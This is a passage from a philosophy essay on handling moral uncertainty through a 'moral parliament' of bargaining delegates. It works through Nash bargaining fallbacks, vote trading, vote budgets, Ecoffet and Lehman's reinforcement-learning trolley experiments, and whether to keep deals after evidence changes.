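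Gustafsson shows that several other methods that avoid comparing the theories' units fail in the same way. He does not discuss the Nash formula, but it fails too. After the argument arrives, the formula selects the partisan option with a 60 per cent chance. The expected value is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 for the favoured theory and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 for the other. Before the argument arrives, the expected value for each theory, if it is true, is 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 3.64. This is better than 3.4 but worse than the 4 from the safe option. If the delegates had bargained beforehand about what to do in either event, they would have agreed on the safe option.

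Gustafsson has two objections to the obvious remedy, which is to make the plan first and stick to it. The person would have to ignore moral evidence that arrives after the plan is made, and it is hard to see why the moment of planning should have special authority over later ones.

For Ruth, the calculation depends on what her versions' weights mean. If a version's weight is the chance that she would arrive at it, then news is more likely to favour the version she would in fact reach, and Gustafsson's reasoning applies unchanged. If the weight is just how much say a version gets, no version is the true one, and each delegate should use the plain 50 per cent chance that the news will favour it. Bargaining after the news is then worth only 0.5 × 4.6 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 3.4 to each delegate, so the case for bargaining beforehand is stronger.

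### Unequal weights and the delegate with 6 per cent

Jenny's compromise can also result when the delegates have unequal weights. Let *p* be the utilitarian delegate's weight, and suppose the bargain starts at the compromise, which is worth 9 to each delegate. The utilitarian delegate might ask for a small chance *t* of its favourite combination instead, in which Jenny kills one person and still funds the extinction work. This would raise its score by *t* and lower the common-sense delegate's score by 19*t*.

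The Nash formula depends on proportional changes in each delegate's gain, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*. With the worst-score fallback, both gains at the compromise are 19. The request raises the utilitarian's gain by a fraction *t*/19 and cuts the common-sense delegate's gain by a fraction *t*. The product increases only if *p*/19 is more than 1 − *p*, so *p* must be above 0.95. The case is symmetrical, so the compromise wins for every *p* from 0.05 to 0.95.

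With the random dictator as the fallback, the heavier delegate has more to hold out for. The fallback is worth 20*p* − 10 to the utilitarian delegate and 10 − 20*p* to the other. Their gains at the compromise are therefore 19 − 20*p* and 20*p* − 1, and the request succeeds if

p / (19 − 20p) > 19(1 − p) / (20p − 1)

This rearranges to 360p² − 740p + 361 < 0, which holds once *p* is above about 0.796. So the compromise wins for weights from about 0.20 to 0.80. Outside that range, the formula mixes the compromise with the heavier delegate's favourite combination. The table shows the resulting chance that Jenny kills someone.

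| Common-sense weight | Separate bargains | One bargain, worst-score fallback | One bargain, random-dictator fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 71% |
| 6% | 94% | 0% | 87% |
| 3% | 97% | 40% | 95% |

The choice of fallback can matter as much as the choice of grouping. When the common-sense delegate has 6 per cent of the weight, changing the fallback moves the chance of killing from zero to 87 per cent. If Jenny replaces the lottery with its more likely result, the common-sense delegate needs about 2.5 per cent of the weight to prevent the killing under the worst-score fallback, about 14 per cent under the random dictator, and half if she decides about the killing separately.

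One argument for letting a delegate with 6 per cent of the weight settle whether Jenny kills someone is that the other delegate, the utilitarian, also gains. Compared with two separate lotteries, the utilitarian gives up a 94 per cent chance of winning a choice worth 1 point to it, an expected loss of 0.94 points. In return, its chance of winning the money rises from 94 to 100 per cent, which is worth 0.06 × 19 = 1.14 points. Its net gain is 0.2 points. The common-sense delegate gains 17.8 points, which explains why the utilitarian can demand better terms when the fallback is the random dictator.

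Under the worst-score fallback, the cutoff of 95 per cent comes entirely from the utilitarian delegate's priorities, since it cares 19 times as much about the money as about the killing. If it cared only three times as much, the cutoff would fall to 75 per cent. The cutoff would not move if the common-sense delegate thought killing a thousand times worse than it does, so the gravity of killing does not explain why the small delegate wins. A small delegate can therefore settle a grave matter only if the large one hardly cares about it and wants something else that the small one can concede.

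I think that makes the result easier to accept, though it doesn't remove the difficulty. The utilitarian's 1.14 points come from avoiding a 6 per cent risk to the money. If nobody will hold the lottery, that risk is as imaginary as the one that made Ruth's family version accept the village. The result is reasonable only if a weight of 6 per cent entitles a delegate to something like a 6 per cent claim on each choice.

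Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss intuitions on both sides. They find it arguably appropriate for someone who is almost certain of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, to refuse to kill for a slightly greater good because killing might be seriously wrong. They also describe Heiyau, who is nearly sure that insects feel nothing but has read that about 10 billion billion of them are alive at any time. She devotes almost all her time and money to insect suffering in case she is wrong, which seems fanatical. Bargaining is less likely to lead to this result because Heiyau's other delegates also care about her time and money, so the insect delegate would have to offer them something they value more.

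### When bundling hurts a delegate

In Jenny's case, both delegates gain from bundling when they have equal weight, so both would vote for it. But bundling can also take from one delegate and give to another without making anything more efficient.

Suppose Ruth's versions have equal weight and must divide her summer between visits to her brother's family and volunteer work on a nature reserve. A whole summer of visits is worth 10 to the family version, a whole summer on the reserve is worth 1 to the conservation version, and part of a summer is worth proportionally less. Both versions also want the system to sell a car that Ruth never uses, and the sale is worth 1 to each. If they don't agree, Ruth keeps the car and spends the summer at home, which is worth nothing to either version.

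If they bargain over the summer alone, and *x* is the share that goes to visits, the formula maximises 10x × (1 − x). The best value of *x* is one half, which is worth 5 to the family version and 0.5 to the conservation version. They then agree to sell the car, which brings the totals to 6 and 1.5.

If they settle both matters in one bargain, the formula maximises (10x + 1) × (2 − x), which now gives *x* = 0.95. The family version gets 10.5 and the conservation version gets 1.05. The conservation version's share of the summer falls from half to a twentieth because the versions added a matter on which they agree.

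Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the weighted average of the logarithms of the gains, so proportional changes in the gains matter. In the bargain over the summer alone, giving another tenth of the summer to visits would raise the family version's gain from 5 to 6 and lower the conservation version's from 0.5 to 0.4. Both are changes of 20 per cent, so there is no reason to change the split. With the car included, the same shift raises the family version's gain from 6 to 7, or by about 17 per cent, and lowers the conservation version's from 1.5 to 1.4, or by about 7 per cent. The car is a large part of what the conservation version can gain, so losing some of the summer is a proportionally small loss. If the car were worth 1.2 to each version, the conservation version would get none of the summer.

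The effect disappears if the fallback already includes selling the car. Each version then starts with 1 point from the fallback, the formula subtracts that point from each total, and the summer splits equally again. The random dictator fallback includes the sale because whichever version wins the draw will sell the car. The worst-score fallback also includes the point from the sale if the designer counts only undominated options, since all of them include selling the car. The effect remains if the fallback is what happens when the system does nothing, or if it takes the worst scores from every option, including pointless ones such as keeping the car.

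A designer might therefore adopt the random dictator as the fallback, which protects every delegate when the choices are independent and yes-or-no. The fallback for the whole bundle is worth as much to each delegate as the separate lotteries would be, and no delegate has to accept less than the fallback.

But the harm can return when the versions almost agree on a matter. Suppose that instead of the car, they have to choose a bicycle for Ruth. Each has a favourite worth 1 to it and 0 to the other, and a third bicycle is worth 0.95 to both. If they bargain over the summer and the bicycle separately, they split the summer equally and choose the third bicycle, which gives the family version a total of 5.95 and the other version 1.45. If they bargain over both at once, still with the random dictator as the fallback, the family version gets about 70 per cent of the summer, and the totals are about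 7.98 and 1.25. The random dictator would not have chosen the third bicycle, so the versions' gains from agreeing on it affect how they divide the summer.

In both cases, the family version would vote to bundle and the conservation version would vote against it. Neither grouping wastes anything, so efficiency can't decide between them. The designer could ask the versions to bargain over the grouping first, but that bargain would also need a fallback in case they disagreed, and the version that preferred the fallback would have no reason to give it up. Someone who controls the agenda could also favour the family version by adding matters that nobody disputes.

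### Small-world consistency and the verdict on bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use Jenny's case to argue for a general requirement. They regard the model that covers every choice at once as the most fundamental, but nobody can use it in practice. Any usable method must therefore give acceptable results when a person models only part of their situation. They also hold that no narrow description of a situation is privileged over the others, so a method should give structurally the same solution under at least a wide variety of them. They call this condition *small-world consistency*, and Nash bargaining violates it.

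Each step of that argument can be challenged. Someone could deny that every narrow description has equal standing. Kaczmarek and colleagues do this by tying the unit to what the agent can decide on at the time. They consider a choice among all four of Jenny's combinations well within a person's abilities, so they endorse the compromise. Someone could also accept the equal standing but deny that the results must match, perhaps because a narrow model is only a rough approximation. That reply is hard to accept in Jenny's case, where the approximation and the full answer differ by a 50 per cent chance of killing someone.

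The main rival to bargaining is maximising expected choiceworthiness, the method Bostrom had doubts about, which adds up weighted scores on a common scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it has no direct counterpart to this problem, provided all the theories agree that the choices are independent. If the numbers in Jenny's table are on a common scale, equal weights give letting two die an average advantage of (19 − 1) / 2 = 9 over killing one, and give the extinction work the same advantage over helping the homeless. She therefore reaches the compromise whether she takes the choices together or one at a time.

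But this depends on where the common scale comes from. One way to construct it is to stretch each theory's scores so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same. If Jenny does this separately for each choice, the killing and the money each become worth 1 on both theories, so both choices are ties. If she does it once for all four combinations, the compromise wins. This version of the rival method has the same inconsistency as the Nash formula. Kaczmarek and colleagues note the problem, and Gustafsson shows that this method, among others, can lead to plans that are worse on every theory.

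In their 2019 preprint, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, though they added that the matter was not completely clear-cut. One of their two main reasons was the small-worlds problem. The other was that the Nash formula can favour a gamble that every theory considers risky as readily as an option that every theory considers safe. They thought the best case for bargaining was its greater resistance to fanaticism. The abstract of their 2023 working paper still tentatively ranks bargaining second.

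In their 2024 article in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead call it an "open question" whether bargaining is better or worse than a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness that derives its common scale from the structure of each theory's scores. They find that both approaches do many of the things that supporters of a moral parliament had hoped for. They also keep their objection about small worlds, and Kaczmarek and colleagues quote the article as calling the dependence on grouping "problematic".

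## Letting delegates trade votes across high-stakes and low-stakes issues

For the delegates to strike a single bargain over both of Jenny's choices, someone must present the choices to them together. In Bostrom's parliament, the delegates can instead make deals across the choices and then vote on each one separately. How well that works depends on what a delegate must give in exchange for a vote, and on whether a deal between two delegates harms a third.

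### One trade, step by step

Suppose the utilitarian delegate has 60 votes on each of Jenny's choices and the common-sense delegate has 40. Under proportional-chances voting, each vote for an option adds one percentage point to its chance of being chosen.

With no deal, there is a 60 per cent chance that Jenny kills one person and a 60 per cent chance that the extinction work gets the money. A delegate that lost both choices would score −10. Starting from there, each delegate adds its chance of winning each choice, multiplied by what the choice is worth to it:

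- The utilitarian delegate expects −10 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 19 = 2.
- The common-sense delegate expects −10 + 0.4 × 19 + 0.4 × 1 = −2.

Now the utilitarian delegate promises to cast its 60 votes for letting two die in the decision about the killing. In return, the common-sense delegate promises to cast its 40 votes for the extinction work in the decision about the money. Both options now have all 100 votes and are certain to win. The utilitarian delegate gives up 0.6 points on the killing and gains 0.4 × 19 = 7.6 on the money. The common-sense delegate gives up 0.4 points on the money and gains 0.6 × 19 = 11.4 on the killing. Both now score 9.

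If the votes take place one after the other, the delegate that gets its way first could break its promise on the second vote. A designer can prevent this by having the delegates exchange ballots when they make the deal, so that the common-sense delegate holds all 100 ballots on the killing and the utilitarian delegate holds all 100 on the money.

### The price of a vote

In this swap, the utilitarian delegate trades 60 votes on the killing for 40 votes on the money, a rate of 1.5 killing votes per money vote. It values a money vote 19 times as much as a killing vote, so it will trade up to 19 killing votes for one money vote. The common-sense delegate has the opposite priorities and will give up a money vote for anything above 1/19 of a killing vote. Both gain at any rate between 1/19 and 19 killing votes per money vote.

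| Terms | Chance of killing | Chance of extinction work | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 60% | 60% | 2 | −2 |
| Best terms for the common-sense delegate | 0% | 63% | 2 | 9.4 |
| Full swap, 60 votes for 40 | 0% | 100% | 9 | 9 |
| One vote for one vote | 20% | 100% | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Best terms for the utilitarian delegate | 58% | 100% | 9.6 | −2 |

Trading votes one for one leaves a 20 per cent chance of killing, even though the rate sounds neutral. Once the common-sense delegate has traded away its 40 votes on the money issue, it has nothing else the utilitarian delegate wants, so 20 votes for killing remain.

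Proportional-chances voting does not determine the rate at which delegates trade votes. If one delegate can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can keep nearly all the benefit for itself, so the chance of killing is close to zero or close to 58 per cent, depending on who makes the offer. The weighted Nash formula gives the full swap if the fallback is the lottery without a trade. A market price would also lead to the full swap, because at any rate strictly inside the range, the utilitarian delegate wants to sell all 60 of its killing votes and the common-sense delegate wants to sell all 40 of its money votes. These sales balance only at 1.5 killing votes per money vote.

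If the utilitarian delegate has a weight of *p*, it loses *p* points on the killing in a full swap and gains 19(1 − *p*) points on the money. It therefore refuses when *p* is above 0.95, but the delegates can still make a smaller trade. When *p* is 0.97, the common-sense delegate has only 3 money votes, and the utilitarian delegate would give at most 57 of its 97 killing votes for them.

In a market, the common-sense delegate would get all 57, because the other side has far more killing votes to sell than the common-sense delegate can buy, which drives down what each one trades for. That leaves a 40 per cent chance of killing, the same as the Nash formula gives with the worst-score fallback. The formula gives the common-sense delegate only about 2 killing votes for its 3 money votes when the fallback is the random dictator. A designer who chooses a fallback therefore also sets the exchange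 rate between killing votes and money votes.

### How trades can leave everyone worse off

With only two delegates, a trade that both accept harms nobody, but with three, a trade between two of them can harm the third. Suppose three versions of Ruth, devoted to family, conservation and music, have equal weight and settle six yes-or-no matters by majority vote.

Ruth is deciding whether to keep a spare room for her nieces and whether to give up flying. The family version of her values is for the spare room by 2 points, but the conservation version is against it by 1 and the music version by 1.5, so it fails. The conservation version is for giving up flying by 2 points, but the family version is against it by 1 and the music version by 1.5, so that fails too.

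The family and conservation versions agree to support each other, so Ruth now keeps the room and gives up flying. Each trader wins 2 points and loses 1, but the music version loses 1.5 points twice. The other four matters have the same pattern, so each of the other two pairs can make a similar trade that hurts the version left out. The table shows each version's running total.

| | Family | Conservation | Music |
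|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After family and conservation trade | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| After conservation and music trade | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| After music and family trade | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each trade helps both versions that make it, but all three versions end up worse off. A version can't avoid this by refusing to trade, because it would still lose 3 points when the other two trade, and it would miss the point it could have gained from each of its own trades.

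*The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) first described this problem in legislatures. Riker and Brams thought that occasional trading probably does good, and that the paradox arises when everybody trades systematically. In their main example, which also has three voters and six proposals, everyone starts with 2 points and ends with 0. The result also depends on the order of the trades. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) describes another sequence for the same voters, in which two of them make the first two trades with each other. Trading then stops with those two voters on 5 points each and the third on −8.

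The trades go wrong because the music version has no say in the deal that costs it 3 points. If every trade needed everyone's consent, it would refuse or demand compensation. Settling all six matters in one Nash bargain also avoids the damage, so it is much better than pairwise trading. Each version has 9 points at stake, and wins 5 under the original majority results and 4 after the three trades. The Nash bargain selects the original results whether the fallback is the worst scores or the random dictator.

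Requiring unanimity to pass each motion would differ from requiring consent to each trade. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in a reply also titled *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox can arise in committees that decide by unanimity too.

Proportional-chances voting doesn't remove the problem either. Without trades, each of Ruth's versions can expect to win 4.67 of its 9 points. The same three trades change one of the three votes on each matter, which lowers each version's expected total to 4.33. Trading continues because an extra vote always improves a delegate's chances, even when it wouldn't change which side has a majority. Each pair can exchange votes on matters worth 1.5 to the seller and 2 to the buyer. After three more trades, each version can expect only 4 points.

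### Whether trading settles down

Each trade changes what other trades are worth, so trading might never end. In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2018) studied this for committees that decide several independent yes-or-no proposals by majority. Voters in their model trade votes only when everyone in the deal would gain if the proposals were decided immediately afterward. An allocation of votes is *stable* if no such deal remains.

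They proved that some sequence of trades leads to stable holdings, however many voters and proposals there are. If only pairs can trade, and they exchange only votes that change the results, every sequence ends. Each trader gives up a vote on a proposal it cares less about for one on a proposal it cares more about, so every trade raises the sum of all voters' votes, each weighted by its holder's stake in that proposal. The committee has a limited number of votes, so this sum can't keep rising.

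A stable result can still be bad. If only pairs of voters can trade, they can get stuck where Ruth's three versions did, with everyone a point worse off and no pair able to fix it. If any group of voters can make a deal, a stable result leaves no Pareto improvement available, because otherwise the whole committee would agree to make it.

Casella and Macé report that, under one definition of farsighted trading, delegates who look further ahead can do worse, because sometimes no sequence of trades leads to stable vote holdings. If these delegates trade at all, they also never reach the combination of results that a majority would prefer to every other, even when one exists. When the proposals are independent, only the combination that wins without any trading can be preferred in this way.

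*Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2017) tested how people trade votes in an experiment with 85 students, who were put into committees of five with two or three proposals to decide. Everyone could see what each proposal was worth to each member. Members had two or three minutes, plus extra time after each trade, to offer a vote on one proposal for a vote on another. A computer then cast the ballots, and the students earned money according to the results.

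Trading stopped at stable holdings in 76 per cent of rounds with two proposals, and in 64 per cent of rounds in each of two set-ups with three proposals. Only 17 to 26 per cent of trades immediately benefited both traders, though this was more than the 1 to 3 per cent in simulations of random trading. More than 40 per cent of trades changed nobody's payoff. Students often collected votes on proposals they cared about without changing the result, perhaps as a precaution against later trades. In every set-up, the most common final outcome was the one that would have won without trading.

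The high rate of stability is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because an extra vote for a side that is already winning can make profitable trades impossible. In the two-proposal set-up, a single random trade had at least a 30 per cent chance of turning unstable vote holdings into stable ones. The journal version, *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2021), also finds less support for the theory's predictions about individual trades than for its predictions about where trading ends up. A designer who only calculates what Ruth's delegates would do need not worry about students' mistakes, but still has to decide who may trade with whom and in what order.

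The most favourable result for trading that Casella and Macé review comes from Xefteris and Ziros, who study votes that people can buy and sell for money. The outcome depends on each side's share of the votes, as it does under proportional-chances voting, so no single vote becomes decisive. If voters don't know each other's preferences, and each is equally likely to be on either side, everyone can expect to do at least as well as without trading. If voters do know each other's preferences, as delegates who know each other's scores would, only the keenest voter on each side buys votes, and total welfare can fall.

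### Giving each delegate a budget of votes

A delegate can also move influence between issues without making a deal. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) describes a method for committees that make a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each member gets a fixed number of votes and can cast more of them on the decisions that matter most to it. If Jenny's two delegates have the same number of votes, they can reach the compromise without negotiating, because the utilitarian delegate can put all its votes on the money and the common-sense delegate can put all its votes on the killing.

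Casella and Macé find such budgets more promising than vote trading. In one theoretical result, giving everyone one extra vote to use on any proposal improves average welfare compared with majority voting, provided the electorate is large, people's stakes are independent, and neither side has an advantage in advance.

They also describe a survey of about 600 Californians, who used either storable votes or a simplified version of quadratic voting on four ballot propositions. Under quadratic voting, casting twice as many votes on an issue takes four times as many credits. The researchers resampled the answers to simulate thousands of elections. The two methods achieved between 80 and 99 per cent of the possible improvement over deciding at random, and majority voting achieved between 72 and 95 per cent. The researchers measured welfare by having each person divide 100 points of importance among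 the propositions, which assumes that the propositions together matter equally to everyone. A designer would have to make a similar assumption to add up the scores of Ruth's versions.

Budgets can work badly when two delegates have unequal weights and know each other's scores. Suppose the utilitarian delegate has 120 votes to divide between Jenny's two choices, the common-sense delegate has 80, and the side with more votes wins each choice. If the common-sense delegate puts all 80 on the killing, the utilitarian delegate can win both choices by putting 81 there and 39 on the money. But then the common-sense delegate can win the money by moving its votes. The utilitarian delegate has enough votes to win both choices against any division of the 80, but any division of its own 120 leaves 60 or fewer on one choice, which the common-sense delegate can win with its 80. At least one delegate would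 therefore always want to change its votes after seeing the other's, so the compromise is no longer secure.

Another method lets delegates report their stakes but limits how many decisions they can mark as important. If a fifth of the matters a version faces are usually important to it, it may mark only 20 of 100 linked decisions as important. It therefore gains nothing by exaggerating its stakes in every decision. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proved that a mechanism of this kind approaches full efficiency as the number of linked decisions grows. Casella and Macé explain that the proof requires stakes to be independent across people and decisions, and requires the planner to know how often stakes of each size occur. Ruth's important decisions tend to be related to each other, so neither condition is safe to assume for her.

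### Vote budgets in trained agents

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tested a vote budget with programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring them the most reward. The programs moved around small grids that represented trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the program diverts it towards someone else. One moral theory counted all harms equally, and the other counted only harms that the program caused.

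Under their method, *Nash voting*, each theory starts with the same budget and votes for or against every available action at each step. The program multiplies the votes by its credence in each theory, takes the action with the highest total, and deducts what each theory spent. Each theory learns to spend its budget to best serve its own aims. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, not to the product formula.

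With a single trolley problem, the theory with more credence always won, no matter how many people were on the track. Neither theory's delegate had a later decision to save votes for, so each spent its whole budget. Ecoffet and Lehman then made the same budget cover two trolley problems in a row, with the number of people in the second unknown. The delegates saved votes when little was at stake in the first problem, and the results became somewhat sensitive to the number of people at risk. Stakes affected the outcome only when one budget covered more than one decision, as with Jenny's bargain.

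Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another problem, the program could push one large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. The theories scored these options as follows when the group had ten people:

| | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all harms | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Counts only harms it causes | −4 | −1 | 0 |

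Diverting the trolley is each theory's second choice and nearly as good as its favourite. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose it, because the theory with more credence could always impose its favourite. The compromise appeared occasionally when the theories were trained without information about which opponent they would face, which made tactical voting harder. Training was often unstable, and a quadratic cost for votes made this worse.

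Ecoffet and Lehman propose an alternative, *variance voting*, which rules out tactical voting because the program calculates the votes directly from each theory's scores. From each score, it subtracts the theory's average and then divides by a measure of how widely the theory's scores vary. If we treat the ten-person case as a single choice and give the theories equal credence, diverting wins with a total of about 0.49, compared with −0.21 for doing nothing and −0.27 for pushing.

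Variance voting is vulnerable to irrelevant options, much as the worst-score fallback was in the example of the application to inject rats with random chemicals. Ecoffet and Lehman added a button that would harm a huge number of people. Neither theory recommended pressing it, but it scored −300 on the theory that counts all harms and −10 on the other. More of the first theory's influence then went to opposing the button, which left less for the trolley, so the theory lost some cases it had previously won. Nash voting did not have this problem.

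### What budgets are for when the scores are known

Committee members can exaggerate how much an issue matters to them, so a committee needs some way to make them reveal their true stakes. Limited voting budgets do this because a member who votes strongly on one issue has less influence left for others. But a system that has calculated Ruth's extrapolated versions already has an estimate of their stakes. The estimate may be wrong, but the system doesn't need to give the versions an incentive to be honest. Ecoffet and Lehman make a similar argument for variance voting, since people's true preferences are hard to find out, but those of a theory represented by a program are easier, in principle, to calculate.

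With known scores, the system can also find good trades without simulating any traders. Suppose two delegates disagree about a list of independent yes-or-no matters. The system divides the first delegate's stake in each matter by the second's and ranks the matters by this ratio. For the utilitarian and common-sense delegates, the ratio is 19 for the money and 1/19 for the killing. Every efficient package gives the first delegate the matters above some cutoff and the second delegate those below it, with a lottery, if any, only for matters at the cutoff. The cutoff acts as the exchange rate, and the system still needs weights and a fallback to set it.

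Budgets keep two of their uses even then. They limit a delegate's total influence, so that a version with strong feelings about everything cannot win everything. Fixed weights and a rule for scaling the scores can do that too, though the scaling rule can cause problems, as it does in variance voting. Budgets also let a delegate save influence for choices that nobody can list yet. A system can calculate the best package for the choices Ruth faces today, but that package can't include a choice that will arise only if her brother falls ill.

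### Bluffs, threats and invented issues

Suppose the utilitarian delegate has 60 per cent of the weight and the designer uses the Nash formula with the worst-score fallback. If everyone reports honestly, Jenny kills nobody and funds the extinction work. But the utilitarian delegate might pretend to care as much about the killing as about the money, reporting 19 points for each. Jenny would then still fund the work, but the formula would add a 20 per cent chance of the killing. By their real scores, the utilitarian delegate would gain only 0.2 points from this bluff and the common-sense delegate would lose 3.8.

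Reading the scores from a model of the delegates, instead of asking the delegates for them, prevents bluffs like this. It would be less reliable if the delegates were simulated people who understood how the system worked, because they might hide what they wanted even from someone who could observe their reasoning.

A threat can work even if the delegates know what each other wants. Suppose both of Jenny's delegates want her to call an ambulance for an injured cyclist, which is worth 5 points to each. The common-sense delegate threatens to cast its 40 votes against the call unless it gets better terms on the money. If it did so, each delegate would lose 2 points. The other delegate might accept those terms to avoid the loss, even though it knows the common-sense delegate also wants the ambulance.

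A rule against threats has to allow ordinary refusals, such as a delegate keeping its votes on money because it was offered too little for them. One workable test is to ask how the delegate would vote if no negotiation were possible. The common-sense delegate would still vote for the homeless, so it may ask for something in return for changing that vote. It would also vote for the ambulance, so it may not ask for anything in return for doing so. The random dictator fallback already works this way.

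Inventing issues is harder to rule out, because the inventor may really want what it proposes. Ecoffet and Lehman worried that under Nash voting a theory's delegate might create high-stakes situations to exhaust a rival's vote budget, but they did not test this. Suppose Jenny's delegates have 100 votes each, and the utilitarian delegate adds a third motion that it slightly favours and the common-sense delegate finds as bad as the killing. If the common-sense delegate puts 50 votes against the killing and 50 against the new motion, the utilitarian delegate can win one of them with 51 votes and still have 49 for the money motion, which nobody else is voting on.

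The Nash formula is less vulnerable to this trick, at least when the random dictator is the fallback. If the weights are 60 and 40, the common-sense delegate would have to think the new motion nearly seven times as bad as the killing before the other delegate could use it to get any chance of killing. But a delegate that can invent motions might find one that bad.

Letting no delegate add to the agenda set by Ruth's circumstances would also exclude useful proposals, such as the village halfway between the city and her brother's town. A better rule might let delegates suggest new options for matters already on the agenda, but leave those options out when calculating the fallback. The village could then win, and a delegate could not improve its bargaining position by suggesting something horrible. Under this rule, a delegate could still exploit a horrible option that Ruth really has.

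Whoever writes the motions can do harm even when the delegates are honest and the list of matters is fixed. Casella and Macé give an example from work by Câmara and Eguia that can be applied to Ruth's three versions. Each version wants a project worth 3 points to it and −2 to each of the others. If they vote on the projects separately, each project loses by two votes to one. If they vote on all three as a single package, it would leave every version 1 point worse off, so all three vote against it.

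Now suppose someone splits each project in half and pairs the halves. A motion for half of the family project and half of the conservation project gives the family and conservation versions 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 points each, so it passes by two votes to one. The other two pairs pass in the same way. All three projects go ahead and every version loses a point, even though nobody has traded, bluffed or threatened. A final vote on the whole combination would prevent this, because all three versions would rather do none of the projects.

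## Keeping or cancelling trades when evidence and weights change

In the trades described so far, both matters were open at the same time, so delegates could exchange votes immediately. But Ruth will make most of her choices one after another, over many years. A delegate that gives way this year in return for support next year gets only a promise, and the promise lapses if the system starts every bargain afresh.

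One of Lloyd's examples can be applied to Ruth's donations. Suppose she has £100 to give to the hospice or a food bank this year, and another £100 to give to the food bank or the conservation trust next year. Her family version and her conservation version have equal weight, so each controls half the money. Both score a pound for the food bank at 2. The family version scores a pound for the hospice at 10 and a pound for the trust at 1, while the conservation version scores the hospice at 1 and the trust at 10.

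If each version spends its own half as it likes, the hospice gets £50, the food bank £100 and the trust £50, and each version scores 750. Both would score 1,100 if the hospice got all of this year's money and the trust got all of next year's. But the conservation version has to give up its £50 first. If the family version then breaks its promise and gives its half of next year's money to the food bank, it scores 1,150 and the conservation version scores 700. A conservation delegate who expected this would refuse the deal, and both versions would stay at 750.

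Ruth's delegates exist only in a calculation, so they can't rely on courts or reputations to enforce a deal, as people can. A promise binds them only if the system carries it over from one calculation to the next. The system has to record what each delegate promised and which later choice the promise covers. If the promise is conditional, the system also needs a test for the condition. For example, the conservation version might promise the family version most of Ruth's free time if her brother falls seriously ill, and somebody has to define "seriously".

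Conditional promises let delegates bargain over choices that may never arise. In Lloyd's theory, all the delegates share the beliefs about the future that the person's present evidence best supports, so each delegate can evaluate a conditional promise as it would any other gamble.

Lloyd also considers deals that the person fails to carry out. If Ruth forgets to pay the hospice this year, Lloyd would still have her give all of next year's money to the trust, because the family version traded for the right to determine what Ruth *should* do this year, and it got that. This makes sense in a theory of how people should act, but it is less convincing for delegates who trade to get results. If a bank error stopped the payment, the family version would have received nothing it cares about, and a designer could reasonably release it from its promise.

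### Tom and Eve

In 2014, the cryptographer Wei Dai described a conditional deal with a strange result. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. Both think the universe is equally likely to support only about 10^120 computing operations or a number far too large to write out. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be vast.

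Tom gains from the deal if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the vast universe as in the small one, and he thinks the ratio is much higher than that. Eve's expected gain is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100,000 = $450,000.

Dai then imagined Tom and Eve as delegates in one person's moral parliament. The delegates who care about vast futures would trade their votes in a small universe for votes in a vast one. Cosmologists' best estimate is now that the universe is small in this sense, so those delegates would have no votes left and the others would control what the person does. Yet Dai still seemed to care about how much value humanity could create with the resources of a small universe. Should someone in that position stop caring because their delegates would once have agreed to a deal that nobody made? Dai returned to the argument in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* and acknowledged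 that a total utilitarian might reject it for various reasons.

The same thing could happen to Ruth without any cosmology. Suppose she has a one in ten chance of inheriting a large estate from an aunt. Her conservation version could do far more with the estate than with her salary, so it agrees to have no influence over her life if she doesn't inherit, in return for full control of the estate if she does. The aunt then leaves the estate to somebody else. Ruth still gives half her weight to the conservation version, but she now lives as if she cared nothing for conservation.

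Even without a deal, it may make sense for Ruth to spend more effort on her family if she has no land to restore. But the deal also takes away the conservation version's say over matters where it could still do some good, such as her annual donations.

A designer could prevent this by forbidding trades, but Dai pointed out that this would bring back the waste that trades remove.

### Deciding for a year or for a lifetime

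One reader replied to Dai that the parliament has a general problem with time. If it decides only for a limited period and gets new weights before the next one, it misses trades across periods that every theory would welcome. If it decides everything at once, it is even harder to use, and it's unclear how the person can then learn anything about ethics. The reader thought the best answer might be for the delegates to bargain over plans that cover every way their weights could change, considering how likely each change is.

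Such a plan grows quickly. If one piece of news arrived each year and could favour either of Ruth's versions, a ten-year plan would have to cover 1,024 possible histories. It would also bring back the problem of Tom and Eve, because a plan that covers every discovery is a collection of conditional deals.

Kaczmarek and colleagues limit each bargain to what the person can decide on at the time. This limit avoids such plans but still allows promises about next year's donations. It doesn't settle whether Ruth should keep those promises after her evidence or weights have changed.

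### Lloyd's rule for cancelling deals

Lloyd calls keeping the deals that the delegates made the "Obvious Response", but prefers the "Nonobvious Response", which is to follow the deals they would have made if they had known what the person knows now. If Tom and Eve had known that the universe was small, Eve would have had nothing to offer Tom, so he would have kept his money. The utilitarian delegates in Dai's parliament would likewise keep their votes. Lloyd argues that the "dead hand" of past evidence should not govern what a person does.

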